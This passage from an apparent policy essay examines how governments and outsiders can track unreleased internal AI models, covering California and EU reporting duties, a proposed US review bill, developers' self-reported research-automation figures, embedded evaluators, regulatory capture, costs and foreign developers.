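California's summaries come closest to what a tracker of internal models needs, but they cover catastrophic risk rather than ability. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer with an internal model far better at mathematics than any public one might have nothing to report about it. The summaries are also confidential. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report, but it covers safety incidents, anonymized and aggregated.

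The EU act applies mainly to models that companies offer on the European market, so a model that a developer uses only for its own research can fall outside it. However, developers who sign the code (Meta declined) must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. The AI Office should therefore receive forecasts from the people who know most about unreleased models, and public forecasting tournaments struggle to obtain such forecasts. If the office published old forecasts with their outcomes, outsiders could score them.

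Illinois has also taken up the regulation of frontier developers in SB 315. If more states adopt California's reporting duty, officials will only receive more copies of the same assessments. The state laws may also face court challenges, because a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to contest state AI laws.

A bill introduced in Congress in November 2026, the American AI Security Act, would go further. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release, along with information on its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review by another 30. But the review begins only when a developer plans to release or deploy a model. Depending on how regulators define deployment, a developer could use a model solely for its own research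 without triggering a review.

### What developers volunteer

Developers also disclose some information about internal models without being legally required to. Much of it appears in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Developers publish these cards when they release the model, so the cards help little in tracking models that are still unreleased.

Figures on how much AI contributes to a developer's own research are more timely. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

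No outsider could have produced these numbers, which is also a weakness because no outsider can reproduce them. Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led. Suppose Claude led 18% of the work in August, and the judging model correctly counted all of it but also wrongly counted a tenth of the remaining 82%. The reported share would be about 26%. The February figure of under 1% suggests that the model was not making errors at this rate then. But the error rate could have risen if Anthropic changed the judging model, or if people and models began to share tasks in ways that are harder to classify.

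OpenAI defined what counts as a research intern, measured its agents against that definition and announced the result. A month later, by its own figures, its agents still failed at most research tasks of four to eight hours, and people had to intervene in over half of the successes at that length. These figures don't contradict the announcement, because OpenAI limited its claim to well-defined tasks. But another company could have decided from the same results that it had not yet reached the goal.

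Developers have an incentive to exaggerate automation because a high figure attracts investors and recruits, and an incentive to understate it because a low figure may reassure regulators. They can also stop publishing a figure once it becomes inconvenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept what AI produces on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". That is also a good standard for companies' claims about their AI.

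Embedded evaluators could supply some of that evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could draw 200 tasks at random and judge independently who had led each one. If the true share was 26%, the sample's estimate would usually fall within six percentage points of it, which is close enough to reveal the hypothetical error above.

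Such evaluators would be useful to the public only if they could choose what to examine and publish what they found. METR's investigation inside Anthropic gave outsiders a growth rate that took unreleased models into account, but the rate came from the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. A company can also abandon a pledge more easily than a legal duty.

### Secrecy, capture, cost and foreign developers

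Critics can object that reports to governments leave the public no better informed. Developers reply that detailed results would help competitors and attackers, and for some tests they are right. The UK institute publishes trends without model names or dangerous details, which is a reasonable compromise. An American official who knows the centre's unpublished results can act on them, but independent researchers can't check them for mistakes.

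The risk of capture is harder to address. An office has a reason not to embarrass developers if it depends on their goodwill, or the government if it depends on politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press that White House officials had recently asked the American centre's staff to report to them informally. Some critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. A legal right to test models would make an office less dependent on developers, but it would not protect staff from political pressure. Publishing on a fixed schedule would help with both problems, because people would notice a missing report.

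Cost is a weaker objection. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Anthropic pays SpaceX $10 million for computing about every six hours. Reporting costs could matter more to small companies, but California's revenue threshold exempts them from the summaries. Skilled staff are probably scarcer than money, since testers compete with developers for the same people.

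American state laws and voluntary agreements have little effect on developers in China. The EU act covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, but not the models they release only at home. This gap is serious, but it is smaller than it looks as long as the strongest known models are American and many of the leading Chinese models have public weights. Outsiders can test models with public weights, as the American centre did with DeepSeek's in 2025.

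Open sources also remain useful where officials have access. The UK institute's trends report uses public data from METR and the testing company Artificial Analysis to estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. Estimates of compute can also show which companies ought to be reporting. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a training run using all of Colossus 2 would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 32 hours, so a developer with a site of that size would struggle to argue that it falls below the threshold.

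Public tests can also expose misleading reports, but only after the model is released. Suppose a developer tells California in March that an internal model poses little risk of serious cyberattacks, then releases it in June. If independent testers find that it can break into well-defended networks, officials will know to question the developer's next summary.
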